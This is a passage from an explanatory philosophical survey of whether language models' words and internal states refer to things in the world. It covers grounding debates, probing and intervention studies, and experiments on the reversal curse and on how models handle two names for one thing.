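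Pronouns seem to depend even more on intentions. If a chatbot writes "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses," Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that nothing determines who "she" is. Stone and Stojnić reply that conventions do much to determine what a pronoun refers to. In "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her," people hear "her" as a mistaken reference to Reagan, although the speaker could easily have meant Thatcher. This suggests that a rule about parallel clauses can override the most plausible intention. The example weakens the assumption that only intentions could settle what a pronoun refers to, though it does not show that conventions settle every case.

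### Libraries and photocopiers

On one view, a language model resembles a library, and its words refer because of the people who wrote its training text. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) calls this view "bibliotechnism" and develops it from the psychologist Alison Gopnik's idea that language models are a "cultural technology" like the printing press. If a faulty photocopier accidentally copies a page from a biography of Shakespeare, his name on the copy still refers to him. The paper calls this reference derivative because it depends on what the biographer wrote.

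Language models also write sentences that nobody has written before. To explain how these could have derivative meaning, Lederman and Mahowald consider simpler programs. One copies single words at random from a collection of texts. Each name it copies refers, but if the words happen to spell out "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they do not form a statement. Another program takes a sentence that someone wrote and replaces the names, producing "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This sentence is false, but it is meaningful because the program preserves the structure of the original. Language models similarly reuse words from their training text and combine them in ways that depend on that text being intelligible, since a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish.

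Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that models respond to statistical patterns and not to intelligibility. They imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English, and whose texts have the same statistical patterns, but whose words mean different things. A model trained on those texts would produce the same output as one trained on English. That is true, but a photocopier would also make the same marks from either community's books, and each copy would keep the meaning of its original. Similarly, if "Peano was Italian" were about soup in the other community's language, it would also be about soup when a model trained on that community's texts produced it.

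### A name nobody had used

When a language model makes up a new name, it has no earlier use of that name to copy. Lederman and Mahowald asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name for them and give facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who criticized the French monarchy in a famous pamphlet, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, though probably nobody had used it for him before. They also consider a model that draws a new picture with typed characters and names its parts, so that the things named would be new too. They expect models to succeed at such tasks but have not tested this systematically.

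A defender of the library view could look for human intentions elsewhere. Lederman and Mahowald consider four places:

- **The people who rate a model's answers during training.** But models without this training can probably coin names too.
- **The developers.** A thermometer's readings can stand even for temperatures that its makers never thought of. But two teams might build the same model, one for conversation and the other to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the first team's model produced words that refer.
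- **The user who asks for the name.** But a program might produce the same request by chance, and Lederman and Mahowald think that the new name would still refer.
- **The reader.** They find this the most promising answer. But a reader could also interpret words that the wind has blown into sand, which do not refer.

Lederman and Mahowald suggest that it is simpler to suppose that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. Supposing this would also help predict the model's answers to further questions about the name. According to interpretationism, which Dennett and Davidson have defended in different versions, a system has beliefs and intentions if they explain its behaviour well. So anyone who thinks interpretationism may be true should count new names as some evidence that models have intentions.

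Their objection about the user is weak by their own standards. If words put together at random do not make a statement, they should not make a request either, so it is unclear that the reply would name anyone. When a person makes the request, she asks for a name for whoever the facts describe, like the police's "Jack the Ripper". The words that state the facts get their reference from the training text, and the new name can get its reference from those words. This explanation works fairly well for Marion Starlight. It would be harder to explain how a label refers if a model coined it, unprompted, for a fault in a program and kept using it.

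Stone and Stojnić think that new names can refer without anyone's intentions. They imagine a friend who gives the same description of Marion Starlight but has confused the facts and means Paul Barras, another figure of the Revolution. They say her words are still about Robespierre, whom the description fits. But if someone guessed "Robespierre", she would say no, and it seems more natural to conclude that she said false things about Barras, just as people may say false things about Gödel. Whom a speaker has in mind seems to matter more than whom the description fits. A description might still fix the reference of a new name when the system that produces the name has nobody in mind.

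### Reference without a way of thinking

Reference may require little of whatever produces the words. The name "Shakespeare" on a photocopy refers to Shakespeare, but the photocopier has no manner of apprehension, since it doesn't think of him as a playwright or in any other way. Luke does have one, since he thinks of Peano, wrongly, as the man who proved that arithmetic is incomplete.

The debate about whether a language model's words refer mostly leaves aside differences in how a thing is thought of. A photocopier can reproduce both "the morning star" and "the evening star", and both phrases will refer to Venus. A language model's phrases could also refer to Venus, even if nothing in the model presents the planet as visible at dawn or at dusk. Externalists hold that speakers can refer to a thing while knowing very little about it, so the fact that a word refers is poor evidence of what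 its producer thinks. Even if a model's sentence "Peano was Italian" is true and about Peano, we still don't know whether anything in the model's activations is also about him and, if so, how it presents him.

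## Grounding: whether a language model's internal states are about the world

When a language model writes "Venus has no moons", the word "Venus" might refer to the planet, as it would on a photocopy, even if nothing in the activations that produced it is about the planet. The activations might only track which words tend to follow which. "Grounding" means whatever would connect them to Venus itself. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a model's activations refer to things and can be true or false, a claim they keep separate from any claim about the text the model writes.

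### The dictionary and the octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked whether someone who knew no Chinese could learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. She could look up one string of characters, but the definition would only be more characters, and however many she looked up, she would never get to a planet or a horse. Harnad thought the rule-following computer programs of the time were in the same position, because their symbols meant something only to the people who interpreted them. He called this the symbol grounding problem.

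In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar argument about language models. In their story, two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers messages itself. Bender and Koller thought the octopus would fail if someone asked it about building a coconut catapult, because it has no experience of such things.

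Language models now often answer such questions plausibly, as Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out. But good answers do not refute the argument behind the story:

1. A language model learns only from form, which is the marks or sounds of a language.
2. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language, such as what a speaker wants to communicate.
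3. Nobody can learn this relation from form alone.
4. So a language model cannot learn meaning.

In reply to the third premise, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that text is not cut off from the world. People write "Venus" near "bright" because Venus is bright. Even the order of words can match the order of events, as in Caesar's "I came, I saw, I conquered". So the patterns in a large body of text contain a good deal of information about the world. But tree rings also contain information about past rainfall, and they are not about rainfall in the way a diary entry can be. The reply therefore removes an obstacle to meaning but does not explain where meaning comes from.

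Another reply rejects the second premise. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe the view of Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill that concepts get their meaning from their connections with other concepts. "Perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although there are no such machines. Text is a rich source of evidence about how concepts are connected. This view works well for a word like "and", whose meaning may be just its role in reasoning, but less well for "Venus", because the same pattern of connections could hold among words for something else, or among the words of Grindrod's artificial language, which stand for nothing.

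The first premise is also out of date, because many models now learn from images and from scores for their answers. But images alone don't solve the problem. Adding pictures to Harnad's dictionary would help a human reader, who can already recognize a picture of a horse, but a network receives a picture as just another list of numbers.

### Five kinds of grounding

Coelho Mollo and Millière call the new version of Harnad's puzzle the vector grounding problem, because language models compute with vectors, or lists of numbers, instead of symbols. These lists are less arbitrary than symbols, since words that people use in similar ways get similar lists. But a similarity between two lists does not connect either of them to the world. Part of the confusion, they think, is that people use "grounding" for five different things:

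| Kind of grounding | What it would connect a representation of Venus with |
|---|---|
| Referential | The planet |
| Sensorimotor | Sensory or motor representations, such as an image of a bright point at dusk |
| Relational | Other words or concepts, such as "planet" and "bright" |
| Communicative | What the other person in a conversation means by "Venus" |
| Epistemic | Stored information, such as an entry in an astronomy database |

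They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem. The other kinds of grounding mostly connect one representation with another, which leaves open what makes the second one about Venus. Harnad wanted to ground symbols in sensory representations, but we would also have to explain what makes an image of a bright point about anything. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that referential grounding is the only relevant kind but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

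A follower of Harnad can answer that the senses do more than supply images, because light from Venus reaches the eye. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, explains that Coelho Mollo and Millière consider this kind of direct contact and deny that referential grounding requires it. This seems right, since we can refer to Aristotle although nobody alive has had direct contact with him. It is less clear that a system could do without direct contact altogether, because people who learn about Aristotle from words learned some of their words by looking at things.

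### From the planet to the network

The final version of the paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), sets two conditions for referential grounding. An internal state must have suitable causal links to a thing, so that it carries information about it. It must also have a history of selection that makes carrying this information its function. Applied to Venus, the account would go like this:

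1. People observe Venus and write about it, so facts about the planet affect what they write.
2. A developer trains a network on this text, and some state in the network comes to carry information about Venus.
3. The network uses this state when it produces answers.
4. Training preserves and strengthens the state because the information it carries helps to make the answers accurate.
5. Carrying that information is then the state's function, much as pumping blood is the function of a heart.

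The model's causal links to the world run through other people, but so do many of ours. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can think about it because they have heard or read about it. By Oreffo's definition, the model's states would still be partly derived, because they depend on what writers thought. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this dependence. They say it concerns how the states acquired their meaning, and that the states keep that meaning without anyone interpreting them.

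The fourth step is harder to defend, because a network learning to predict text succeeds when it gets the next token right, whether or not the text is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on feedback training. If judges always prefer the answer with more truth and fewer falsehoods, success depends on how the world is as well as on how people write. A model that still occasionally makes things up could have grounded states, because a state can have a function that it sometimes fails to perform.

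Changing the octopus story shows what this adds. Suppose the islanders build the catapults the octopus describes and report whether they worked, and the octopus keeps only the habits that led to working catapults. The reports are still just signals, as a sceptic can point out, but the octopus now has some of its habits because of what happened to real coconuts.

Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that predicting text may sometimes be enough to make a model's internal states about the world. Each fact can be stated in many ways, so a network that tracks the facts can predict text more efficiently than one that memorizes sentences. They expect this mostly in limited domains with strict rules, such as board games.

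Grindrod objects that it would be odd if a fairly marginal stage of training determined whether a model has intentionality, since models can do most of what impresses us without that stage. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that how impressive a system is and whether its states are about anything are separate questions. A simple animal can have states that are about things, while a complicated system may have none. This is a fair answer, but it still seems somewhat odd that a network's states could barely change during feedback training and yet go from being about nothing to being about Venus.

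Imagine a network whose weights are set at random and happen to match those of a trained model exactly. The two would give the same answers to every question. But Coelho Mollo and Millière say that the random network's states are about nothing, because it has no history. Millikan said the same of Davidson's duplicate in the swamp. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that even a brief period of training would begin to change this.

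On this account, a language model's states can be about the world without a camera or a robot body, and having one does not guarantee that they are. A network called CLIP learned to match images with captions, but on this view its states probably represent nothing beyond what the matching requires. In a robot system called SayCan, a language model breaks instructions into steps, but nobody adjusts the model when the robot fails, so giving the robot better arms would not change what the model's states are about. Training a model on whether its movements succeed is different because the results can then shape its states.

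None of this is meant to show that models understand anything. Neurons in the visual cortex can represent edges, and even signal an edge that isn't there, without understanding what an edge is. Havlík (2023), in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, makes the stronger claim that the models' language is grounded and that they understand it. In a comment on a blog post by Coelho Mollo and Millière, Wojciech Kryszak worries instead that their conditions are too easy to meet. An ordinary industrial controller also has internal states that engineers have tuned to guide it successfully. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that such a device represents temperature in a very simple way, but then saying that a model's states are "about Venus" would mean much less than it seems to.

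### Referential profiles

Rhee thinks the debate has relied too much on the picture of a single hook joining a word to a thing. We can't inspect such a hook in another person's mind. We judge that someone is talking about Paris because she can distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas, answer questions about it, accept corrections and stay on the subject. Rhee calls the basis of these abilities a referential profile, a structured set of descriptions, memories, perceptions, feelings, inferences and social practices that together lead to a particular thing.

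According to Rhee, people have such profiles because they see things, remember them and take part in social life. A language model does none of this, but it can inherit part of a profile from text. Human dealings with the world shape the language in the training data, and training turns the relations among words into relations among numbers. The resulting profile is spread across the network and may overlap with others. The surrounding text determines which parts become active, so "Venus" can lead to the planet in one sentence and the Roman goddess in another. Rhee concludes that if models have reference at all, it is derivative and depends on human practice.

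A referential profile is a good candidate for what a manner of apprehension might be in a network, since it includes how people describe a thing and what they infer about it. It explains less well which thing the profile is about. Most people's profile of Gödel includes the proof, but in Kripke's story Schmidt found it. Rhee can reply that the name's history leads to Gödel, since he accepts that reference passes from speaker to speaker. In that case, the history mostly determines which object the name refers to, and the profile explains how a model stays on the subject.

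### Changing what is inside

Researchers can test whether a network contains information about something by training a small separate program, called a probe, to read that information from the network's activations. A well-known example is Othello-GPT, which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. Goldstein and Levinstein report that probes could tell from the network's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 percent.

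A probe can find information that the network doesn't use. A cook can tell from a fridge's hum that it is running, but the fridge makes no use of the hum. In a later study, Neel Nanda and colleagues therefore changed Othello-GPT's activations directly. They found that the network encoded each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they flipped a square from "yours" to "mine", the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, even though the input moves were the same.

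Researchers at the AI company Anthropic have done similar experiments with representations of places. In 2024 they found a pattern in one of the company's Claude models that was active for both text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it. When they held the pattern at ten times its normal maximum, the model generated text describing itself as the bridge. In 2025 they prompted a newer model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly output "Austin". When they replaced the activity associated with Texas with activity associated with California, the output changed to "Sacramento".

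These experiments show that the networks use the information, not just that their internal states correlate with it. The bridge experiment is weaker evidence, since the pattern may simply make words about the bridge more likely. In the Dallas experiment, the new answer was the right one for California, so the network was still using the rest of the question. This is good evidence that the internal state functions in the network as a representation of Texas would.

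It is harder to show that the state is about Texas rather than about what people write about Texas. The Othello-GPT example obscures this difficulty because a complete list of moves determines where every piece is. A model that tracks the board is therefore tracking something that follows from its input, whereas no amount of text determines how many moons Venus has. Millière and Buckner also report research suggesting that Othello-GPT combines many local rules, some of which conflict, and has no single consistent method for working out the board.

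Goldstein and Levinstein also cite structural evidence from studies in which the relations among a model's internal states for colours mirror the relations among the colours themselves. Such matches are easy to find, so Millière and Buckner require that the system's success depend on the match. Even then, if two things had the same structure, both would match the same states, and something else would have to determine which one the states are about.

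If a state's function depends on its history, intervention experiments can't settle whether a model's internal states are about the world. A randomly created duplicate of a trained model would respond to every intervention exactly as the trained model does, although on this view its states are about nothing. Researchers would also need to know how the model's states came to do what they do.

### Being wrong about Venus

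A state that is about Venus must be able to be wrong about Venus. Suppose a state in a network is usually active for Venus but sometimes for Mars. To call its response to Mars a mistake, we need a reason to say it is supposed to respond to Venus. The selection condition is meant to provide that reason.

Given a standard of correctness, researchers can look for the source of an error. Millière and Buckner's example is a model that writes a plural verb after a singular subject. A probe may show that the network has encoded the subject as plural. If researchers then change only that state to "singular" and the model writes the correct verb, that is some evidence that the network had represented the subject wrongly.

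Researchers could apply the same test to a false sentence about a planet. Suppose a model writes that Venus has two moons, which is true of Mars. The model may have represented Mars instead of Venus, represented Venus as having two moons, or had no state about either planet's moons and produced a common pattern of words. If researchers could correct the sentence by changing a state for the number of moons, while leaving the state for the planet unchanged, it would be reasonable to say that the model had been wrong about Venus.

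This test still doesn't distinguish the planet from people's opinions of it. In the early twentieth century, some scientists thought the clouds of Venus might hide lush vegetation. A language model could be trained on the writings of people who believed this, with feedback from judges who believed it too. If it then described the plants of Venus, its states would be wrong about Venus but right about what people thought. Coelho Mollo and Millière's example assumes that the judges rank answers by their truth, but real judges can only rank them by what they believe to be true.

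A defender of grounding can say that people's beliefs about Venus are usually true because they have observed it, so a state that tracks Venus will usually earn high scores from human judges. But a state that tracks those beliefs will also earn high scores, and will do better whenever the judges are mistaken. In Millikan's example, a frog's signal is about food because food kept the frog's ancestors alive. It is much less clear what plays that role for a language model. The case for grounding is stronger when the world itself determines the score, for example when a program runs or crashes, or when a robot picks up a cup or drops it, so it may be easier for a model's states to be about cups than about Venus.

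In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a model's states might have content that doesn't match any human concept. A state could group part of what we know about Venus with something we would never connect with it, because the grouping helped the model predict text or earn high scores. Asking only whether the state is about Venus or about what people write would then be a mistake. They say a good theory would also have to explain how such a state could be wrong and predict what happens when researchers change it.

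### A book that nobody wrote

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for books about the morning star, and it recommends *A Thousand Dawns of Venus*, which does not exist. It names a real historian as the author and adds a year and a short summary. If the user believes the chatbot and goes to the library for the book, her thought of it has an intentional object but no real object, like Teresa's thought of Sophie's dog. Whether anything in the model also had an intentional object is a separate question.

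The network may have produced words that often occur in titles, followed by words that often occur in summaries. In that case, there was no object until the user read the answer. Or, before the title appeared, the network may have had a state that represented a book about Venus by that historian and guided everything it wrote. That would be closer to Le Verrier's thought of Vulcan, which had a definite place in his theory.

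Researchers could test whether the network represented a book before naming it by looking for that state before the title appears and changing its subject from Venus to Mars. If the title, summary and chapters all changed accordingly, the network probably did represent a book beforehand. Asking the chatbot more questions would not settle this, because it could describe the chapters consistently just by drawing on the title and summary already in the conversation.

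Causal theories could explain this case even though a non-existent book can't cause anything. The network could have grounded states for the historian, for Venus and for books in general, and combine them, just as people can think of a golden mountain because they know about gold and mountains. If training favoured recommending books that exist, the combined state would be wrong, and we could explain the error without supposing that there is a non-existent book for it to be about. If the user had asked for the title of an imaginary book, the same combination would not be an error.

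Calling the book an intentional object in the full sense would be a further step, since an intentional object is what a thinker has in mind. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that models have states with content, and such states may exist in systems that do not think. If they are right, an invented title can be a misrepresentation even though nobody thinks of the book until someone reads the title.

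## Identity under two names: tests on language models

Ava believes that Hesperus is shining but not that Phosphorus is, because she does not know that they are the same planet. Researchers can put a language model in a similar position by teaching it a fact about something under one name and then asking about it under another.

Venus would be a poor test because a model could answer correctly by repeating familiar sentences that say the morning star is also the evening star. An invented example avoids this. Suppose researchers train a model on documents about a novelist called Orla Venn, one of which says that she was born in Cork. Other documents describe the detective stories of Thomas Rusk, and one says that "Thomas Rusk" is Venn's pen name. The researchers check that the model can say where Venn was born, then ask where Rusk was born and whether Rusk and Venn are the same person.

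| Are Rusk and Venn the same person? | Where was Rusk born? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| "No" or "I don't know" | Wrong answer or none | The model lacks the identity. |
| "Yes" | "Cork" | The model has the identity and uses it. |
| "Yes" | Wrong answer or none | The model has the identity but fails to use it. |

A model without the information that two names refer to the same thing is in the same position as Ava. She isn't irrational, because she couldn't work out by thought alone that Hesperus is Phosphorus. A model that has this information and uses it is like the astronomers after their discovery. But a model that has it and regularly fails to use it is unlike a rational person either before or after the discovery. People sometimes fail to put two facts together, but they usually see the connection when someone asks.

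### Sorting mentions by what they name

*On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) examines whether models' activations group together mentions of the same thing. The researchers ran sentences about people, places and organizations through GPT-2, two sizes of Llama 2, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and recorded the activations at each name. They scored how well the activations separated into one group per thing, with 1 as a perfect score.

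The models scored between 0.8 and 0.9 on names that belong to several things, such as "Georgia", which is both a country and an American state. They scored between 0.66 and 0.8 on things that have several names, such as the rugby team known as both "Māori All Blacks" and "New Zealand Maori Rugby". In Llama 2 7B, the score for things with several names rose from 0.3 at the input to 0.81 at the eighth layer, as the network processed the surrounding words.

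Scores fell sharply when the two names had very different spellings. For example, the basketball team Saski Baskonia is also known as Taugrés, and on pairs like this Llama 2 7B scored only 0.5. These pairs are the closest to Hesperus and Phosphorus, because the spelling doesn't show that both names refer to the same thing.

The researchers first compressed the activations with a method that uses the correct groupings, so the scores show that the activations contain the information, but not that the models use it. Sentences about the same team also tend to be similar whichever name they use, which may explain some of the grouping. But the researchers report that models predicted words better when their activations separated things better, which is some evidence that the models use the information.

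### Answers that change with the name

Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can recall a fact about something when the question uses a different name for it. They took alternative names from Wikipedia redirects, such as the one from "NYT" to the article on *The New York Times*. Using 14,672 facts and 15,888 pairs of names, they asked 13 models the same questions under both names. Pythia-12B correctly identified David Guetta as a DJ but identified Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms, as an actor.

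In a pilot study of 14,489 question pairs, Pythia-12B was right under one name and wrong under the other 23.7 percent of the time. This figure understates the model's inconsistency, because the other pairs include 6,775 that it got wrong under both names. Of the questions it answered correctly under the main name, it got about 40 percent wrong under the alternative.

In the main study, all the models were inconsistent to some degree, including OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Changes in spelling or punctuation mattered least, and aliases and abbreviations mattered most. Larger models were often more consistent. Sometimes a model did better with the less usual name. For example, Pythia-12B gave baseball as José García Castro's sport, but correctly gave soccer for Pepillo II, the same man.

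To test whether Pythia-12B could tell when two names referred to the same thing, the researchers asked it questions such as "Is NYT an initialism for The New York Times?" It accepted 33 percent of the true pairs and rejected 71 percent of the false ones, an average of 52 percent, where guessing would give 50. So in many cases the model may have been in Ava's position, or it may just have been bad at yes-or-no questions. It recognized initialisms about as well as it recognized longer versions of names, although its factual answers were more consistent for the longer versions.

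An unusual name can also make a question sound awkward, and the awkwardness alone may lower the score. Semenov and Sennrich (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks*, found that Llama 2 7B got 67 percent of facts right in fluent Czech but only 58 percent when a template produced clumsy sentences. A good two-name test should therefore include questions that are just as awkward but keep the original name.

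Nishida and colleagues also counted how often names appeared in the training text of ten of the models. The combined frequency of all a thing's names helped predict whether a model answered correctly, in addition to the frequency of the name in the question. The effect was small, with a correlation of 0.14 for Pythia-12B after allowing for the frequency of the name in the question, but it appeared in all ten models. A model that stored facts separately for each name should not show this effect, so what a model learns under one name seems to help a little with the others.

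### The reversal curse

A description can also serve as the second name. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Some facts were written with the name first and others with the description first, each in 30 different wordings. The researchers then tested whether the model could give the description when prompted with the name, and the name when prompted with the description.

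| Order in training | Correct when asked in the same order | Correct when asked in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When given a description it had seen only after a name, the model gave the right name no higher a probability than a random name. So it showed no sign of having even partly learned the link in reverse. Larger models and more training data did not help.

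They found a similar pattern with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33 percent of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him as her son. This is weaker evidence because the researchers did not know what was in GPT-4's training text, which probably mentioned the celebrities far more often than their parents.

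Berglund and colleagues connect the failure to the symmetry of identity. If Barrington is the director of the film, then the director of the film is Barrington. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" does not always follow from "A is B". For example, "Lassie is a dog" doesn't tell us which dog someone means by "a dog". The Barrington test avoids this problem because the description is meant to fit only one person.

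The trained model could often say who Barrington was, but it seems to have learned only to continue one phrase with another, not that the name and the description belonged to one person. People also recall things more easily in the order they learned them, which is why the alphabet is hard to say backwards. But a person who knew that Barrington had directed the film would normally think her a likelier answer than a stranger when asked who directed it, whereas the model did not favour her name.

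### A problem of binding

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, argue that the trouble comes from how networks get from names to things. They first trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on facts in which each invented person was a single item with its own list of numbers. The networks learned to reverse facts they had seen in only one direction, so transformers can learn that relations run both ways. They scored between 0.81 and 0.98 on a measure that equals 1 when the right answer always ranks first.

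The difficulty appears when names stand in for the people. Wang and Sun suggest that one cause is inconsistent representation. A network represents Tom Smith in its early layers when it reads his name, but in its late layers when it is about to produce the name. Ordinary training does not ensure that these representations match. By contrast, they say, someone who reads about the host of the 2024 Summer Olympics and about the centre of the French Revolution connects both with Paris. This is true only of readers who already know that both descriptions refer to Paris, but those readers can usually get from the description to the city and from the city to the description.

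The other suggested cause is that learning about one person changes what the network has stored about others. Suppose *a* and *b* are its lists of numbers for two people, and a layer computes them from activations *α* and *β*. If we leave out some details of the network, one step of training on both people changes *a* by

Δ*a* = −*η*‖*α*‖²*g*ₐ − *η*(*α*·*β*)*g*ᵦ

Here *η* is the step size, and *g*ₐ and *g*ᵦ measure how the network's error varies with *a* and *b*. The first term corrects *a*. The second changes *a* because of an error about *b*, and it is zero only if the two sets of activations don't overlap (*α*·*β* = 0). Similar names tend to produce overlapping activations, so learning about Tom Smith may disturb what the network has stored about Tom Stone. In tests of a modified network, reversal got worse as more people shared a first or last name.

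This explanation is promising, though most of the evidence comes from small networks and invented names. It also fits Recanati's theory of mental files. A network given one item per person starts with a file for each person, but an ordinary language model has to build its files from names.

### Teaching the reverse direction

Early remedies changed how models were trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model that learns partly by filling in blanks, got about 80 percent on a reversal task where Llama got 0. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on both ordinary and reversed text, keeping names intact when reversing it, and also got much better results on reversal.

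But better answers don't show that a model now stores one fact about one thing. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models to restore words hidden in the training text. BERT-large then correctly answered 86.4 percent of reversed questions about invented celebrities, and Gemma 3 4B answered 45 percent. Ordinary training produced almost no correct answers. When the researchers stopped hiding the celebrities' names, so that the models never had to predict them, both scores fell to 0.

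The models' activations for a fact and its reverse stayed far apart, and in Gemma the difference between them looked no more distinctive than the difference between two unrelated facts. The models seemed to have stored the fact and its reverse as two separate entries. The tests could detect only simple, linear patterns, so they may have missed a more complicated link between the entries.

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a remedy that doesn't add the reversed facts to the training data. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 1B, a model with about one billion parameters, on 100 invented couples. After training only on sentences like "The husband of Alice is Bob", the model could almost never say who Bob's wife was. When the researchers added statements such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and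 "The name of Bob is Bob", and repeated the original facts six times, its score rose to about 50 percent. A similar test with parents and children gave about the same result.

Frege would have found this odd, because "Alice is Alice" tells nobody anything new, yet such sentences changed what the model could do with facts it had already learned. "The name of Alice is Alice" never worked in place of the sentence about Alice's husband, which also shows the model a question about a wife with "Alice" as the answer. The model also tended to learn a shortcut and answer that Bob's wife was Bob. It scored nearly 100 percent when each name was a single token, but only 10 percent when names had three tokens. This fits Wang and Sun's view that part of the difficulty is getting from a name to a person.

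### Facts in the prompt

Berglund and colleagues found that the reversal curse disappears when the fact is in the prompt. When the prompt includes the fact that Barrington directed the film, a model such as GPT-4 can easily name the director. Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave models the same information either in the prompt or through further training, and found that models generally drew conclusions more flexibly from the prompt. But models could sometimes reverse a trained fact when it belonged to a larger body of connected knowledge.

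A printed phone book shows why this might be so. A single entry can be read in either direction, but finding an entry in the whole book is much easier with the name than with the number. Similarly, a network can compare two names directly when both are in the prompt, but it must retrieve a stored fact starting from the name in the question.

A model that writes out its reasoning may be able to write down that Jack Back is David Guetta, then answer using what it learned about Guetta. Nishida and colleagues allowed most of their models only 15 tokens and counted only the first line, so they measured immediate recall. A person might also need a moment to remember who Jack Back is.

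Names can still affect answers when the other information is in the prompt. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026), a study of whether models detect mock politeness, reports an experiment that changed the characters' names in 170 scenes but kept the dialogue and relationships. The scores of four models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, fell by an average of 3.5 to 9.7 percentage points, but the score of a model specially trained for the task did not fall. If the stories were in the models' training data, the original names may have helped the models recall what happened.

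### When the names should not be swapped

In an opaque context, a good reasoner must sometimes refuse to swap two names, even when she knows they refer to the same thing. To include this in the two-name test, we could tell a model that Rusk is Venn, that Maya does not know this, and that Maya believes Venn lives in Cork. The model should conclude that Rusk lives in Cork if Maya is right, but not that Maya would say Rusk lives there. A model that always swaps the names, or never does, will get part of this wrong.

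In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 XL and BERT-large handle two expressions for the same thing. "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos" are true in the same circumstances. "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" and "She wants to meet the first person in space" may not be, since she may not know that Gagarin went into space. The researchers trained a probe on the models' activations to distinguish the two kinds of pair, and it was right every time. But it could do this just by relying on verbs such as "wants". When they joined both kinds of clause in one sentence, so that the verb alone was no longer enough, accuracy fell to about chance, 50.4 percent for GPT-2 XL and 51.0 percent for BERT-large.

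Informal tests of later models also found errors. *LLMs' Understanding of Natural Language Revealed* (2024) reports that a model, told that Mary taught her little brother that 7 + 9 = 16, wrongly inferred that she taught him that 7 + 9 = √256. The paper attributes the error to the nature of neural networks, which it calls "purely extensional", meaning sensitive only to what a term stands for and not to how the term presents it. But a purely extensional system would treat David Guetta and Jack Back alike, and Pythia-12B did not. Networks often distinguish two names for one thing when they should not, so the errors about belief need some other explanation.

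Newer work mostly tests whether models can distinguish beliefs from facts. A report by Science Media Centre Spain describes a study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that tested 24 models on 13,000 questions. The most recent models were more than 90 percent reliable at telling true statements from false ones, but had trouble with false beliefs in sentences beginning "I believe that". *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) extends this work from "believe" to 18 verbs. *CogToM* (2026) includes cases in which someone mistakes one thing for another because it looks or smells like it, much as Anscombe's hunter mistook his father for a stag. A model could do well on all of these tests and still handle two names for one thing badly.

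### Two ways of thinking or two sets of words

The failures could mean that models represent the same object in several ways and do not always connect them, or that models have only associations with words and represent no object at all.

A model whose answer changes with the name might still be thinking about the thing named, or it might have only associations with words. Pierre would call Londres pretty and London ugly, yet he is thinking of a city both times. It is more revealing that, once he learned they were the same city, he would revise at least one of those beliefs and could use what he had learned under one name to answer questions that used the other. A system with only associations with words might just learn "Londres is London" as one more phrase to repeat.

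Models often behave as the word-association reading predicts when they rely on facts from training, but much more like Pierre after he learns the truth when the facts are in the prompt. The separate entries that Coda-Forno and colleagues found also fit the word-association reading, though someone who thinks of one person in two ways might also store facts about him twice. But models can also tell the two Georgias apart, group different names for one team and benefit from what they learned under other names. Word associations could produce all of this, but the more reliably a model carries new facts from one name to another, the more it behaves like someone who thinks of one thing in two ways.

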